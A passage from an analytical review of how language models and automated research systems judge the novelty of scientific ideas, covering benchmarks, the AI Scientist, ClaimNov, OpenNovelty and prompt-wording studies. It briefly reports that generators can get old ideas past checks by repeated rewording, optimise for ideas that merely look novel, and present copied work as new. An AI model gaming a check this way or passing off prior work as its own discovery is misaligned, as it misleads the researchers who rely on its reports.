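A judge that was always right would therefore match either committee on only about 87% of the papers. A program that rejected every paper would match them on 77%, so perfect judgment would score about ten percentage points higher than no skill.

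The 87% figure is probably a little high. Under this calculation, a perfect judge would accept only 13% of the papers, far fewer than the committees did. If it had to accept as many as the committees did, it would agree with a committee on about 83% of the papers, assuming that both the papers' merit and the committees' errors followed normal distributions.

Disagreement between reviewers also limits how closely a model's scores can match theirs. Huang reports a correlation of 0.586 between the two committees' average scores. If their errors were independent, a perfect judge's correlation with one committee would be the square root of that, about 0.77. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.46 in *Navigating Ideation Space* is well below this, though the two figures come from different papers and different experts.

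*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that low agreement among reviewers limits how well any outside system can match them. But that limit is higher than the reviewers' agreement with one another. A perfect judge would match either of two NeurIPS committees more often than they matched each other, because only one side would be making errors. So a model that agrees with reviewers more than they agree with each other isn't necessarily copying their mistakes.

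Disagreement among reviewers is a poor explanation for the RINoBench scores, because Schopf and Färber removed the papers with the widest disagreement and averaged the reviewers' scores for the rest. Some of the labels are surely still wrong, but a model whose ratings roughly matched the reviewers' should do better than one that always answers 3.

### Novelty scores that follow acceptance

Matching reviewers' novelty scores may not require much knowledge of earlier work. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected ICLR papers from the same two years that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. Whether a paper was in the high or low group correctly predicted ICLR's decision to accept or reject it 93.5% of the time for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. Reviewers may reject papers because they aren't novel,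 or they may give low novelty scores to papers they already dislike.

RAG-Novelty, the method from SchNovel, matched these scores best, with a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. Liu and Zhai take this as evidence that the method was measuring general quality. But nearly all the accepted papers were in the high-novelty group, so there was little variation in novelty for any method to detect.

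Two further tests are more convincing. Liu and Zhai replaced the summary of retrieved papers with the summary for a different paper, chosen at random, and the correlation hardly changed (0.68). The model apparently rated the title and abstract and ignored the earlier work. They then added an exact copy of the paper to the collection that RAG-Novelty searched. This should have made the paper look much less novel, but the score fell for only 28% of the papers.

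## Novelty checks inside automated research systems

Reviewers judge finished papers, but an automated research system has to judge an idea before it runs any experiments. If its novelty check fails to recognize an old idea, the system wastes resources repeating known work and may write it up as a discovery. If the check mistakes a new idea for an old one, the system discards it, and the people running the system may never learn that the idea existed.

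### How the checks search and compare

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, generates machine-learning ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) describes how it checks whether an idea is new. A language model writes a search query, and the program sends it to Semantic Scholar, an online index of academic papers. The model reads the titles, abstracts and other details of up to ten results, then either gives a decision or writes a new query, for at most ten rounds. The program looks for a set phrase such as "decision made: not novel" in the model's reply and discards ideas the model rejects.

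Some searches end without a decision, and according to Liu and colleagues, the released code counts these ideas as not novel. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) ran the AI Scientist's prompt on 32 ideas. 18 of the searches ended without a decision, so more than half of the verdicts came from this default.

Shahid and colleagues built an alternative, the Idea Novelty Checker, which works in three steps:

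1. It retrieves candidate papers. One search uses keywords and likely titles that a language model suggests, and another looks for passages similar to the whole text of the idea. If the user supplies a few starting papers, the checker also collects papers related to those.
2. It re-ranks the candidates. A program first keeps the 100 papers whose titles and abstracts are closest in meaning to the idea. A language model then picks the ten that best match the idea's field, purpose, mechanism and method of evaluation.
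3. It compares the idea with those ten papers. A language model that has seen 15 examples labelled by experts gives a verdict and explains it.

An idea counts as new if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new field. This is close to the patent-law test of anticipation, because an idea fails only if a single paper matches it on every point. The rule is also lenient, since repeating a known experiment with a different outcome measure counts as a new idea.

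The re-ranking step made a large difference. The full checker recognised 52 of 58 old ideas as old. When Shahid and colleagues told the model to rank papers by general relevance instead, the checker recognised only 8, even though the two lists of ten had about eight papers in common. Either the other two papers were usually decisive, or small changes to the list can change the verdict. The test included no new ideas, so it can't show how many of those the full checker would reject.

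Shahid and colleagues also compared their prompt with two others on the 32 ideas, giving each prompt the same ten papers per idea. Their prompt matched the experts' judgments on 81% of the ideas and the best competing prompt on 78%, a difference of one idea. The same two people labelled both the examples and the test ideas, which gave the checker an advantage.

### Early warnings

Beel and colleagues ran the AI Scientist on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas of their own, neither really new. The system generated ten more and labelled all twelve novel. One was micro-batching, a standard technique in which a model learns from a few examples at a time. Another was "e-fold cross-validation", a recent method for testing models, which can be found by searching for its name on Semantic Scholar.

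Twelve ideas in one field are too few to give a reliable error rate, and Beel and colleagues mention that the system rejected some ideas in earlier trials. But several of the misses were easy cases. For e-fold cross-validation, the earlier papers used the same term and were in the index the system searched.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for copies more systematically. They used an idea generator that Chenglei Si and colleagues had built in 2024. In that team's own study, experts had rated its proposals as more novel than those by human researchers. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume that each proposal copied something and to look for the source. The experts assessed 50 documents: 36 new proposals from the generator, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist.

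A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if a large part of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed seven documents at score 5 and five at score 4, or 24% of the 50 documents. The share was 36% when it included cases in which no author could be reached.

Gupta and Pruthi call all of these plagiarism, but only a score of 5 comes close to meaning that an earlier document disclosed the idea. A document with a score of 4 combines several sources, so the objection is closer to a lack of inventive step. The instruction to look for copying may also have made the experts too suspicious. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered four scores by two or more points, and the 24% includes those corrections. However, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

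One of the confirmed copies was a published example called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its "resonance graph" corresponds to the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method also matches part by part. The expert reviewers in the original study had not noticed the overlap.

Si and colleagues' generator has its own check, which collects up to 100 papers, picks the ten most similar to the proposal, and asks a language model whether any of them is substantially the same. This removed only about 1% of proposals. Authors confirmed that 7 of the 36 new proposals, or about 19%, were copies. If those 36 were typical, about 19 copies remained for every proposal the check removed, so it caught at best about one copy in twenty.

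Gupta and Pruthi tested whether the search or the comparison was at fault by having GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it was given the originals alongside them, but only 51.3% when it had to find the originals through Semantic Scholar. GPT-4o recognised 89.0% and 68.5% in the same two tests. As in the patent tests, both models missed more copies because of the search than because of the comparison. The tests included only copies, so they didn't measure how often the models would wrongly call an original idea copied.

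### Counting both kinds of error

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu and colleagues audited novelty checks for both false alarms and misses. They tested their own check, ClaimNov, and seven existing ones. Six of those come from the first and second versions of the AI Scientist, Si and colleagues' generator, and three other research systems, CoI-Agent, ResearchAgent and AutoResearchClaw. The seventh is ScholarEval, a separate tool for scoring ideas.

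A good novelty check should reject 380 proposals that are disguised copies of 95 recent machine-learning papers, four per paper, and accept the same proposals once the original papers are removed from the collection. It should also accept 400 generated ideas that a labelling model classified as new at the time and as appearing in later research.

Every check used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge, except AutoResearchClaw's, which only compares words.

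| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with original removed (of 380) | False alarms on 400 later ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

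Si and colleagues' check caught every copy, but it also rejected 359 of the same proposals when there was no original to find. Because it rejects almost everything, its verdicts are little help in judging whether an idea is old. The first AI Scientist also caught every copy, but in 88 cases the papers it named didn't include the original, so a person who opened them would have found no good reason for the rejection.

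ScholarEval caught no copies in the audit by Liu and colleagues, partly because of the pass mark they chose. The tool gives a score but no pass mark of its own, and every proposal passed theirs. With the best possible pass mark, it would have caught 359 copies but also wrongly flagged 29.5% of the later ideas.

ClaimNov had the best overall result, but its lead over CoI-Agent is uncertain. CoI-Agent raised 15 false alarms and ClaimNov raised 6. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's and four of ClaimNov's were on ideas that the generator had derived from a single starting paper. When Liu and colleagues accounted for such clusters, they found no statistically significant difference between the two checks.

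These results also look very different from the early warnings. Si and colleagues' check removed about 1% of proposals in 2025 but 96% of the later ideas in the audit. The AI Scientist's check passed all twelve of Beel and colleagues' ideas but rejected half of those in the audit. The audit used a newer model as judge and replaced the online search with a small collection of closely related papers. Nobody has measured the effects of these two changes separately. A published error rate applies to a check with a particular model and set of documents, so anyone who changes either should measure the errors again.

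### How ClaimNov reaches a verdict

ClaimNov compares a research proposal with earlier papers claim by claim, much as a patent examiner does with a claim chart. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, extracts one to four claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, a method, a result or a resource such as a dataset. It has already done the same for the abstracts of the earlier papers. For each claim in the proposal, the program then finds the 10 to 40 earlier claims of the same type that are closest in meaning, taking at most one from each paper.

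GPT-4o-mini then rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one:

| Level | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated | 0 |
| 2 | Same topic only | 0.25 |
| 3 | Partial coverage, with important differences | 0.5 |
| 4 | Strong coverage, with minor details missing | 0.75 |
| 5 | Full coverage | 1 |

The program sorts these values from highest to lowest and averages them, giving each value half the weight of the one before:

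coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

A claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage.

Suppose someone proposes to study algae in self-watering plant pots (the problem) by putting copper in the reservoir (the method). To keep the arithmetic short, each claim has only three matches. An article about copper in rain barrels covers the method at level 4, and the other two matches are at levels 2 and 1. The coverage of the method is

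(0.75 + 0.25/2 + 0/4) / 1.75 = 0.5.

All three matches for the problem are at level 2, so its coverage is 0.25. ClaimNov combines the claims using fixed weights: 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources. The proposal's coverage is

(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33,

and its novelty score is 0.67.

With this average, a claim that one paper fully covers gets a coverage of only about 0.5 if the other nine matches are unrelated. Under patent law, that one paper would be enough to defeat the claim. The same effect appeared in the audit, where a heavily disguised copy got a novelty score of 0.52 even though one earlier paper strongly covered three of the proposal's four claims.

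ClaimNov rejected that proposal anyway, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes the final decision, not the score. The model reads the proposal and its claims, the matching earlier claims with their levels, and the abstracts of up to eight of the papers those earlier claims come from. It then judges whether one paper does substantially what the proposal describes. If it rejects the proposal, it also names that paper and the claims the paper covers.

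Liu and colleagues tested how much the list of matched claims helps by giving the same judge the eight nearest abstracts instead. The judge caught slightly more copies (373), but false alarms rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. When they replaced the judge with fixed cut-offs on the scores and levels, the check caught 349 copies and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the later ideas. The judge therefore mainly helps to catch copies, and using the list of claims makes it flag fewer new ideas by mistake.

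### Proposals with one old part

Most research reuses something, so a proposal can contain an old contribution and still be worth pursuing. To test how novelty checks handle such proposals, Liu and colleagues took 100 of the later ideas and had a model add the main contribution of one earlier paper to each. A good check would pass these hybrids and identify the old part.

ClaimNov passed 91 of the 100, and CoI-Agent passed 76. The first AI Scientist passed 18, and Si and colleagues' check passed none. AutoResearchClaw and ScholarEval passed all 100, but they pass nearly everything.

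Liu and colleagues tested a stricter rule that rejects a proposal if any earlier paper establishes its central claim. They asked the judge about each paper separately and rejected the proposal after a single "yes". The rule caught all 380 copies, but it also rejected 197 of them after the originals were removed, and 56.8% of the later ideas.

Part of the problem is that the risk of a mistake grows with each paper the judge checks. If a judge wrongly matches a new idea to 8% of papers, independently each time, it will reject 57% of new ideas after comparing each with ten papers (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The judge is also given only one paper at a time, so it can easily treat one familiar part as the whole idea. ClaimNov's judge is given the old claim alongside the new ones.

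ClaimNov was much worse at identifying the source of the old part. It ranked the right paper first for only 25 of the 100 hybrids, while BM25, the ordinary word-matching method from the patent tests, did so for 74. Liu and colleagues suggest using ClaimNov for the verdict and a separate ranking for the source. Together, the two would have passed 67 hybrids and identified the right paper for each.

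The hybrids state the borrowed contribution openly, which helps word matching. Liu and colleagues also used 160 conference papers in which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper contained one of the contributions. Word matching ranked that earlier paper first for 26% of them, and ClaimNov did so for 21%. A ranking by closeness of meaning did best, with 37%.

### Old ideas that nobody planted

ClaimNov's 97% catch rate comes from proposals that each restate one whole paper. The audit also includes some evidence on how ClaimNov handles more natural repetition.

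Liu and colleagues had people check 45 of the 400 later ideas against the 20 most similar earlier papers. The annotators judged that 17 of the 45 had already been done. ClaimNov had rejected none of these 17, and CoI-Agent had rejected two. Liu and colleagues had deliberately included suspicious cases in the sample. After correcting for that, they estimate that only 60% of the 400 ideas were new.

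If 40% of the later ideas were old, ClaimNov should have rejected about 160. It rejected only six, so it would have missed at least 154. Its rate of "false alarms" may be as low as 1.5% because it rarely rejects generated ideas, whether new or old.

A second group of ideas gave a similar result. Liu and colleagues tested 407 generated ideas that another language model had matched to earlier papers that seemed to contain them. ClaimNov rejected 18% of these ideas, while the same judge reading plain abstracts rejected 55%. Annotators checked 15 ideas from this group and agreed that nine were already done. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieves ten matches per claim rejected one of the nine. The judge with plain abstracts rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that annotators considered new.

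These numbers are rough, because only one annotator judged each idea and experts often disagree on such questions, but across both groups ClaimNov rejected just one of the 26 ideas that a person judged already done. I think this is better evidence than the 97% of how it would perform inside a research system, because such a system produces these kinds of ideas. A disguised copy repeats all of a paper's main contributions, so the match is easy to see once the claims are side by side, while an idea that shares a paper's core but differs in several details may get only partial coverage on every claim.

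The small collections are another limit, because search was the weakest step in Gupta and Pruthi's test. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the collections from 20 papers to about 200, still a tiny fraction of the literature, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised copies, down from 35. CoI-Agent caught 35 of the same 40 in the larger collections, but it rejected eight of them after the originals were removed, compared with one for ClaimNov.

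Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguises, generated the ideas and judged them. A model may more easily recognise a copy it reworded itself, or may favour its own ideas. Liu and colleagues repeated the judging with two models from other companies. GPT-OSS-120B caught 83% of the copies and Llama 4 Maverick 88%. Both rates are lower than Sonnet's, but both models are also weaker, so the difference doesn't show how much Sonnet gained from judging its own work.

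Finally, the audit tests each idea once, while some systems, such as CoI-Agent, send a rejected idea back to the generator with the reason and repeat this until something passes. A generator that keeps rewording an old idea will eventually get it past a check that is right most of the time. If the check misses 3% of old ideas and attempts are independent, the chance of getting one through in 20 attempts is 46%. Liu and Zhai warn that research systems could end up optimising for ideas that only look novel. Liu and colleagues piloted a loop of repeated rejection and revision with 40 ideas, but ClaimNov rejected only three on the first attempt and CoI-Agent only one, too few to show the effect of repeated rejection.

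### Tools that report to a person

Other tools leave the decision to a reader, who can open the retrieved documents and disagree with the tool. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, designed for peer review. It starts from a finished paper, extracts the main task and up to three claimed contributions, and writes 6 to 12 search queries. In one example, the searches returned 2,328 results, which filters reduced to 73 papers. A language model then compares the contributions with the full text of the closest papers, one paper at a time, and outputs "can refute", "cannot refute" or "unclear".

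A "can refute" verdict must include a quotation from each paper. The program checks that both quotations appear in the texts and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if either is missing. This protects authors from invented objections, but it also discards some correct ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that tradeoff and warn that "cannot refute" only means that none of the retrieved papers refuted the claim. The tool also doesn't read figures and can't tell whether two formulas are equivalent, so it could overlook copied mathematics.

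By January 2026, Zhang and colleagues had run OpenNovelty on more than 500 conference submissions and published the reports, but they were still planning to measure its accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a simplified imitation of it in their audit. When the imitation rejected only proposals whose contributions were all refuted, it caught 379 of the 380 copies and wrongly rejected 11.5% of the later ideas. When it rejected any proposal with at least one refuted contribution, it wrongly rejected 55.8% of them. The imitation used a different search and read abstracts instead of full papers, so these figures apply to the approach rather than to OpenNovelty itself.

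The review pipeline in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* writes a paragraph on a submission's novelty, as a reviewer would. It collects the papers the submission cites, adds others from five keyword searches, and ranks them all. GPT-4.1 then compares the submission with the top 20, relying mostly on their abstracts and introductions. On 182 machine-learning submissions, the pipeline's conclusions agreed with those of human reviewers 75.3% of the time, compared with 62.8% agreement among the reviewers themselves.

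That comparison favours the pipeline because Afzal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to run it, to turn the reviewers' scattered remarks into the reference assessments, and to judge whether the pipeline's assessments agreed with them. They also wrote the prompts after studying the same 182 submissions. In a separate comparison, three doctoral students preferred the pipeline's assessments to the human ones 36% of the time and called it a tie 41% of the time. This result is more convincing, but it doesn't show whether the pipeline found the right earlier work.

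The pipeline rated the submission's novelty more favourably than the reviewers did in 16.3% of comparisons and less favourably in 3.0%. The pipeline also depends heavily on the submissions' reference lists. When Afzal and colleagues used keyword searches alone, only about a third of the top ten papers stayed the same. Someone with a new idea and no reference list would have to rely on those searches.

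FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, offers an agent called Owl, formerly HasAnyone, that answers questions of the form "Has anyone done X before?" Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues (2025) write in *FutureHouse Platform* that they have benchmarked Owl rigorously and that it outperforms leading models with search. Skarlinski says in Anthropic's promotional article *FutureHouse powers scientific discovery agents with Claude* that Owl "emphasizes recall" and searches across fields.

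The results in Skarlinski and colleagues' announcement come from LitQA, which tests how well an agent answers questions about the scientific literature. They report the share of all questions that the agents answered correctly and the share of attempted answers that were correct. Neither figure measures how often Owl is right when it reports that nobody has done something. An agent can answer well from the papers it finds and still miss a paper showing that an idea has already been done.

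## What happens when the same novelty judge is asked in different words

The error rate of a novelty check depends on the wording of the question as well as on the model and documents it uses. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), Noy Sternlicht and colleagues from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Microsoft measured the effect of wording. They gave the same ideas to the same language models, changed one feature of the set-up at a time, and counted how many verdicts changed.

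### Ideas from the top and bottom of a conference

The ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference no longer publishes novelty scores, so Sternlicht and colleagues took their labels from the text of the reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which a reviewer explicitly praised or disputed a paper's originality. One reviewer wrote that a proposal was "extremely close to NEAT", an earlier method. Another dismissed a paper as "procedural integration of existing components". A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

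A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, ICLR accepted it, and its average rating was in the top tenth of its research area. Papers labelled "not novel" met the opposite conditions, including a rating in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 that were not. Opus 4.6 then removed experimental results from the abstracts, so each described only an idea.

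Like ICLR's older novelty scores, these labels reflect quality as well as novelty. Some of the reviews may also have been written by language models. Zhang and colleagues cite the response to this problem that ICLR's organisers published in November 2025.

For a second comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 154 ideas, each in one attempt, given only the name of a research area and no access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each idea was less novel than the accepted paper they paired it with. The human-only set compares novel papers with rejected ones, and the mixed set keeps the same novel papers but replaces the rejected ones with the generated ideas.

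The judges were three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). In single judging, a model was given one idea and decided whether it was novel enough for a top conference. Each verdict was the majority of three calls. In paired judging, a model was given two ideas from the same area and chose between them. It did this six times, three times in each order, because judges can favour whichever idea comes first. A three-three split counted as wrong.

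Single verdicts get a macro-F1 score, here the average of the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel". For each class of ideas,

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts for the class / (all verdicts for the class + all ideas in the class).

If 150 ideas are novel and a judge calls 100 ideas novel, 75 of them correctly, its F1 for novel ideas is (2 × 75) / (150 + 100), or 0.6.

### Removing the sentence about reviewers

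The standard prompt for pairs casts the model as a senior reviewer, defines novelty, warns against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods, and asks which idea is more novel. Sternlicht and colleagues compared it with several others, including three short ones:

- **Reviewers, novel:** reviewers for a top AI conference judged one idea novel and the other not. Which one did they judge novel?
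- **No reviewers:** which of the two ideas is novel?
- **Reviewers, more novel:** reviewers for a top AI conference judged one idea more novel than the other. Which one?

The table gives the share of the 154 pairs in the mixed set that each judge got right.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers, novel | No reviewers | Reviewers, more novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 60.4% | 36.4% | 33.1% |
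| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 92.2% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 100.0% | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 79.2% | 56.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% | 59.7% |

GPT-5.4 was right 93.5% of the time when the prompt included a sentence mentioning the reviewers' verdict, and 40.9% of the time when it didn't. Without that sentence, it chose the wrong idea in 76 pairs and the right one in 63, with 15 ties. Removing the sentence lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by less than six percentage points.

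The sentence about reviewers probably didn't make the models better at judging novelty. On the human-only set, the "reviewers, novel" prompt changed no judge's accuracy by more than four points compared with the standard prompt. It helped only when one of the two ideas came from a model. No reviewer had seen the model's ideas, so the judges may have picked the idea that looked more like a real conference paper. The prompt is adapted from one by Chenglei Si and colleagues that asked which of two papers a conference had accepted.

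Results on human papers also didn't predict which judge would be steadier on generated ideas. Deleting the sentence lowered Opus 4.6's score on the human-only set by about 21 points, largely because it tied on more than a third of the pairs, but lowered GPT-5.4's by only 7. On generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was by far the less robust of the two.

### Why changed verdicts are errors whatever the labels

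GPT-5.4 got 144 pairs right with the sentence and 63 without it, and its verdict changed on 86 pairs, or 55.8%. If each pair has one right answer, at least one of the two verdicts on each of those 86 pairs is wrong. At least 86 of the 308 verdicts are therefore wrong, so GPT-5.4's average accuracy across the two prompts can't be above 72%, whether or not the test's labels are correct.

The two prompts can have different correct answers, because reviewers can be mistaken about what is novel. GPT-5.4 might therefore be right both times, but only if the reviewers' opinion and the truth differed on more than half of the pairs. The two prompts that mention reviewers have the same correct answer, because if reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not, they also judged the first more novel. GPT-5.4 got 144 pairs right with one of these wordings and 92 with the other, so its answer changed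 on at least a third of the pairs.

Some variation is normal. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, covers nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, on tasks such as recognising toxic text. Changes that should make no difference, such as asking again, adding random characters to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two smaller, older OpenAI models each make the same 29 comparisons 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the answers differed from the model's usual one. Neither figure comes from novelty judging, but 55.8% is so much higher that chance variation can't explain it, especially as each of GPT-5.4's verdicts already combined six calls.

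Wording can also decide which of two idea generators looks better. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from Opus 4.5 with ideas from Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with ideas from GPT-5.1. Nobody knows which system in each pair has more novel ideas, so they measured only how often switching prompts changed the verdict, which ranged from 13% to 56.5% of the time. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the "reviewers, novel" prompt. A developer could report either number, and readers couldn't tell that another reasonable prompt gave a different result.

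A judge that never changes its verdict may still be wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the longer idea would be perfectly consistent, whether or not that idea was new.

### Judging one idea at a time

Scoring ideas one by one may be safer than comparing them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this on general answers to users' questions. They took the answer that a model had rejected in a comparison and rewrote it to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. This changed about 35% of the paired preferences but only 9% of the results based on single scores. A paired prompt pushes the model to find a difference, so the model can base its choice on an irrelevant one.

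Single novelty verdicts are not reliably steadier than paired ones when the prompt is reworded. They changed more than paired verdicts on the human-only set, and both changed a lot on the mixed set. Removing the standard prompt's warnings against trivial combinations raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on the human-only set from 0.67 to 0.77 but lowered Opus 4.6's from 0.81 to 0.74.

This is probably because the two models started with different thresholds. With the warnings, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.59 for novel ideas and 0.74 for ideas that weren't novel, which suggests that it rejected too many. Opus 4.6 was fairly balanced. Weaker warnings would make both models accept more ideas as novel, which would improve GPT-5.4's judgments but make Opus 4.6's worse. *Is this Idea Novel?* found that models erred the other way and avoided the lowest scores, so a prompt that corrects one model's bias may worsen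 another's.

### Common remedies

Sternlicht and colleagues also tried changes that developers often expect to help or to be harmless. The table shows the worst and best effects on any judge, in percentage points, for pairs in the mixed set.

| Change to the standard set-up | Worst effect | Best effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before answering | −3.9 (GPT-5.1) | +5.8 (Opus 4.5) |
| Five abstracts of related work | −5.2 (GPT-5.4) | +15.6 (Opus 4.5) |
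| A third as many calls per verdict | −9.7 (Sonnet 4.5) | −2.6 (Opus 4.6) |
| Idea rewritten as a purpose and a mechanism | −11.7 (Sonnet 4.5) | +1.9 (GPT-5.4) |

More reasoning made surprisingly little difference. In the whole study, reducing it never cost more than seven points, and it sometimes helped.

Repeated calls helped mainly by preventing ties. Opus 4.5 tied on 33% of the mixed pairs with two calls per pair and on 18% with six. Yagubyan found that a judge needed 11 calls on average before its majority verdict had a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 calls. But a majority vote only shows what a model usually answers to one prompt. GPT-5.4's results with and without the sentence about reviewers differed by 59 points with two calls per pair, and still differed by 53 with six.

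Rewriting the ideas in a common format also tested whether the judges were reacting to how human and generated abstracts sound. The prompts affected the rewritten ideas in the same ways, sometimes more strongly. Without the sentence about reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 22% on the mixed set. It also fell to 59% on the human-only set, so the model's apparent steadiness on human papers depended on the format of the ideas.

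### How retrieved papers misled the judges

Retrieval gave a large gain to two of the six judges on the mixed pairs and little or nothing to the rest.

To see whether a better search would fix this, Sternlicht and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the other six, unlimited web searches. It scored 0.78 macro-F1 on single ideas in the mixed set. Opus 4.6, given five abstracts chosen in advance, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. So a strong model with a good search tool can still judge novelty less well than a cheaper set-up. But because the two set-ups used different models, the result doesn't show that searching more made GPT-5.6 Sol worse.

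The five abstracts turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts on single ideas into wrong ones. To see where retrieval went wrong, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which all three calls were right without the abstracts and wrong with them.

In five of these cases, GPT-5.4 dismissed an idea that reviewers had praised. One paper proposed a way to measure the distance between probability distributions by combining two techniques, tree-slicing and a Sobolev distance. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 judged the techniques old but their combination new, as the reviewers did. When it was given an earlier paper on each technique, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Sometimes a single similar paper was enough for GPT-5.4 to dismiss an idea. This happened with an idea about teams of AI agents in which one agent misdescribes an image and the others amplify the mistake.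 The earlier paper described a similar effect within individual models.

In the other five, GPT-5.4 accepted a generated idea that it had previously rejected. One example is "ChemoSense", a proposal to represent tastes and smells by linking them to images, text, sound and molecular structure. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 called it a broad combination of known components. The five abstracts covered topics such as predicting a smell from a molecule. None described the whole proposal, so the model decided that ChemoSense was new, as if those abstracts were all of the prior art.

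The instructions probably contributed to this. When the researchers added the abstracts, they also told the judge to assess novelty "in relation to the provided related work", so GPT-5.4 was partly doing what the prompt asked. The ten cases come only from verdicts that retrieval made wrong, but GPT-5.4's overall score rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73, so the abstracts must have corrected other verdicts. A better prompt might ask the judge to combine the abstracts with what it already knows and to consider that the search may have missed something.

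Retrieval has also helped little outside machine learning. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rate hypotheses that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. A web-searching version of OpenAI's o4-mini picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel only 43% of the time, partly because model judges gave so many ideas nearly the same score. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% in biology, so the ratings follow patterns that a model can learn.

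Sternlicht and colleagues found that two elaborate novelty checks scored lower than the cheapest prompt without a search. The two were the AI Scientist's check and the Idea Novelty Checker, which four of the study's six researchers had helped to build. With Opus 4.6 on the human-only set, the cheapest prompt cost $2.43 in total and scored 0.74. The AI Scientist's check cost $77.91 and scored 0.65, and the Idea Novelty Checker cost $30.11 and scored 0.56. Across both sets and two models, the cheapest prompt scored 8 to 29 points higher than the elaborate checks.

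### Are the generated ideas really less novel?

The accuracy figures for the mixed set depend on the assumption that each generated idea is less novel than the accepted paper it is paired with. A computer science professor checked this by judging 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. Sternlicht and colleagues chose mostly pairs where the assumption looked weakest. Opus 4.6, the best judge under the standard prompt, had got 25 of the 30 wrong. The professor preferred the human idea in every pair and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

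This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was wrong on those 25 pairs and the labels were right. It also suggests that few labels are wrong, though 30 correct pairs out of 30 would still be plausible if only about 90% of all pairs were labeled correctly. Four of the pairs used ideas from GPT-5.4, which is too few to support the assumption for stronger generators.

The check depends on one professor, who spent about ten minutes on each pair, enough to recognise a familiar idea but not to search the literature thoroughly. The professor may also have been able to tell which ideas were generated, since many were vague. One comment called an idea a "generic shallow combination" of old techniques and pointed to a well-known earlier paper. That comment is a judgment about how much the idea adds, and doesn't establish that the earlier paper had disclosed the whole idea.

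### Recognising a copy and judging an advance

These results seem to conflict with the tests by Gupta and Pruthi and by Liu and colleagues, in which models that had the original papers recognised most of the disguised copies.

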